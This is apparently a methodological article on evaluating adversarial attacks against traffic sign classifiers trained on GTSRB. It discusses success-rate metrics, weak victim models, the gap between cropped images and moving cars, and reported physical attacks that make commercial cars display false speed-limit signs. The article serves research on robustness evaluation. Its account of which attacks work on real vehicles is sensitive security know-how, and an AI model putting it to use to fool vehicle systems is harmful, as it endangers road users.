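Models trained on different datasets can have similar accuracy but differ greatly in how easily attacks fool them. Zhang and colleagues compared two adversarially trained models, one for clothing pictures with 86.1% accuracy and one for CIFAR-10 with 87.0%. White-box attacks fooled the clothing model on 6.4% of images and the CIFAR-10 model on 37.9%, even though the attacks on clothing could change each pixel about three times as much.

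They also showed that accuracy can stay the same while a model becomes much easier to attack. When they reduced the contrast of handwritten digits by 30%, accuracy went from 98.2% to 98.4%, but the attack's success rate rose from 9.7% to 82.45%, even though they also cut the perturbation limit by 30%. GTSRB contains many dark and low-contrast images, so an attack's success rate could depend heavily on the lighting in the sample. Brightening the images or removing the dark ones may change the success rate without visibly affecting accuracy.

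Weak victim models are hard to spot on GTSRB. Many studies attack a small network that the researchers trained themselves. An accuracy of 95% or 96% only matches a linear classifier from 2011, though it may sound respectable. A low query count against such a network could reflect an efficient attack or a victim that almost any attack would fool.

Attacking several victim models helps separate these explanations. A useful set would include a modern network with ordinary training, an adversarially trained one and the small network from earlier papers. Researchers can also run a strong white-box attack within the same perturbation limit. If it succeeds on every image with perturbations far smaller than the limit, the task is easy, and a high black-box success rate is unremarkable.

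### Mistaking one speed limit for another

In an untargeted attack, reading "speed limit 60" as "speed limit 50" counts as much as reading a stop sign as a right-of-way sign.

GTSRB makes it easy to produce the milder kind of error, in which a classifier confuses similar signs. Stallkamp and colleagues sorted the 43 classes into six groups: speed limits, other prohibitions, signs that end a restriction, mandatory signs, danger signs and signs with a unique design. Most classifiers erred mainly on speed limits and triangular danger signs. They usually mistook a sign for another in the same group, recognising the shape but not the number or symbol inside. People also confused similar danger signs, for example a general danger sign with a traffic light warning, or a winding road with a deer crossing.

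These were errors on unaltered images, but an untargeted attack tends to cross whichever decision boundary is easiest to reach, and that will often lead to a similar sign. The total success rate hides the difference. Suppose two attacks run on the same 1,000 images:

| Result | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label from the same group | 750 | 400 |
| Wrong label from another group | 150 | 400 |
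| Not fooled | 100 | 200 |
| Success rate | 90% | 80% |
| Success rate, other groups only | 15% | 40% |

Attack A has the higher success rate, but attack B causes far more errors that turn one type of sign into another.

Sign groups are only a rough guide to how dangerous an error is. Misreading a 30 km/h limit as 80 is an error within the speed limit group, yet a car travelling at 80 has about seven times the kinetic energy it has at 30. Mistaking 60 for 50 would mostly delay the traffic behind. A fuller measure would weight each pair of true and predicted labels by severity, though choosing the weights involves judgement. Publishing the number of errors for every pair lets readers apply their own weights.

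Targeted attacks avoid part of the problem, because the researcher chooses the wrong label in advance. But when targets are random, the mean query count depends on the mix of easy and hard label pairs. Results for a few named pairs, such as "stop" to "right of way" and "30" to "80", are easier to interpret.

Unequal class sizes also affect the overall success rate. If an attack succeeds on 95% of speed limit signs and 60% of all others, its success rate is about 72% when every image has equal weight, because a third of the images show speed limit signs. It is about 67% when every class has equal weight, because speed limits make up only 8 of the 43 classes. Researchers should state which average they use.

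### From cropped images to moving cars

GTSRB's images are already cropped to the sign, whereas a car's software must first find the sign in a view of the whole street. The detection dataset that Houben and colleagues built from similar footage has images of 1,360 by 800 pixels. A sign of 32 by 32 pixels fills about 0.1% of such an image.

The detector also determines how the sign is cropped for the classifier. Houben and colleagues score a detection by dividing the overlap between the detected and true boxes by the total area the two cover, with a threshold of, for example, 0.6. A box of the right size around a 32-pixel sign still scores 0.6 if it is 8 pixels too far to one side, but the classifier would then receive an image with a quarter of the sign missing. A faint adversarial pattern tuned to the exact GTSRB crop might not work on that image.

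Poorly centred signs can cause errors even without an attack. Stallkamp and colleagues attribute two of the winning committee's mistakes to inaccurate annotations that left the sign off-centre.

Many physical tests skip detection too. Ji and colleagues printed their altered signs on A4 paper, photographed them with a phone from 0.5 to 1.5 metres and cropped the photographs before classifying them. The attack succeeded on 78.3% of the photographs against the model they built it for and on 43.3% to 51.7% against the other three. Success fell with distance even over that short range, and a car has to read signs from much further away.

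An altered sign also has to fool the classifier from more than one viewpoint, which can multiply the number of queries needed. In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used NES to make ten ImageNet images that kept their false label when rotated by up to 30 degrees either way. This took a mean of 3.78 million queries per image, about 150 times the mean for images that only had to work unrotated, even though the rotated images had twice the perturbation limit. The number of queries needed for a physical sign could exceed the count for a single GTSRB photograph by a similarly large factor.

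Cars see a sign in many successive frames, and the software may combine them. One common design in commercial systems is spatial memorisation, in which the car remembers a sign it has detected until it has passed the place where the sign applies. This affects attackers differently depending on their goal. Suppose a sign is in view for 30 frames and the result in each frame is independent:

- An attacker who wants to hide the sign must succeed in every frame. With a 95% chance per frame, the attack works on only 0.95^30, or 21%, of drives past the sign.
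- An attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there may need to succeed only once. With a 5% chance per frame, the attack works on 1 − 0.95^30, or 79%, of drives.

Successive frames are not independent, so the real figures would be less extreme, but a success rate per image cannot be used as a success rate per drive. If an attack turns one sign into another, the outcome depends on whether the system keeps the first, latest or most frequent label.

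*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign classifier, using printed signs that consistently fooled one car in real driving. Researchers later ran the first large-scale test of published attacks on commercial sign recognition systems. Some attacks succeeded 100% of the time against a particular function of a particular system but did not carry over to others, and success rates overall were much lower than expected. They identified spatial memorisation as a potential major reason.

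Attacks that create false signs can succeed much more often than attacks that hide real ones. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested its DiffSign attack on cars from two leading brands. The testers drove each car past the fake sign ten times and watched the dashboard to see whether a speed limit or "children crossing" sign appeared. After each run they moved the car away so that the detection would not carry over to the next one. The overall success rate was 97%. The drives all took place on one sunny afternoon, and even ten successes in ten runs would be compatible with a true rate of about 74%. Still, the result shows that commercial systems can be vulnerable even though hiding attacks often fail on them.

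None of these tests measures how well GTSRB results predict results on cars. Measuring this would require running the same attacks on both and comparing the rankings. Until someone does, a high success rate on GTSRB is a reason to test an attack on a car, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often the attack would work there.

Query counts are even harder to apply to real cars. If each drive past a sign takes five minutes and produces one label, 1,000 queries take 83 hours. But Ilyas and colleagues point out that the owner of a self-driving car could take it apart and query the system many times by feeding images directly into it. How hard each query is to make depends on the attacker's access to the car, which no image dataset can represent.

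### Why researchers should still use GTSRB

Separating classification from detection is also GTSRB's main strength. Houben and colleagues argue that testing the two stages independently shows where a system's faults lie. If an altered sign fails to fool a complete car, the cause could be the printing, the lighting, the detector, the classifier or the car's memory. On GTSRB, a researcher can hold everything fixed except the classifier's input.

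GTSRB suits controlled tests of a single change to an attack, such as the earlier comparison of SimBA and M-SimBA. The result applies to that setting, and the next test of the change can use larger images.

GTSRB is also useful for finding bugs. Before a long ImageNet run, a few hundred signs are enough to check that the code counts every query, stays within the perturbation limit after rounding and stops at the right moment. These checks work even if the signs are not independent or the victim model is unrealistic.

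GTSRB's tracks complicate the statistics, but they also allow an experiment that CIFAR-10 and ImageNet do not. A researcher can create a perturbation for one image of a sign, use the sign's annotated position and size to fit it onto the other 29 images in the track, and count how many are then misclassified. This would show how quickly an attack stops working as the car approaches, and how many more queries it takes to find a perturbation that works on half the track or all of it.
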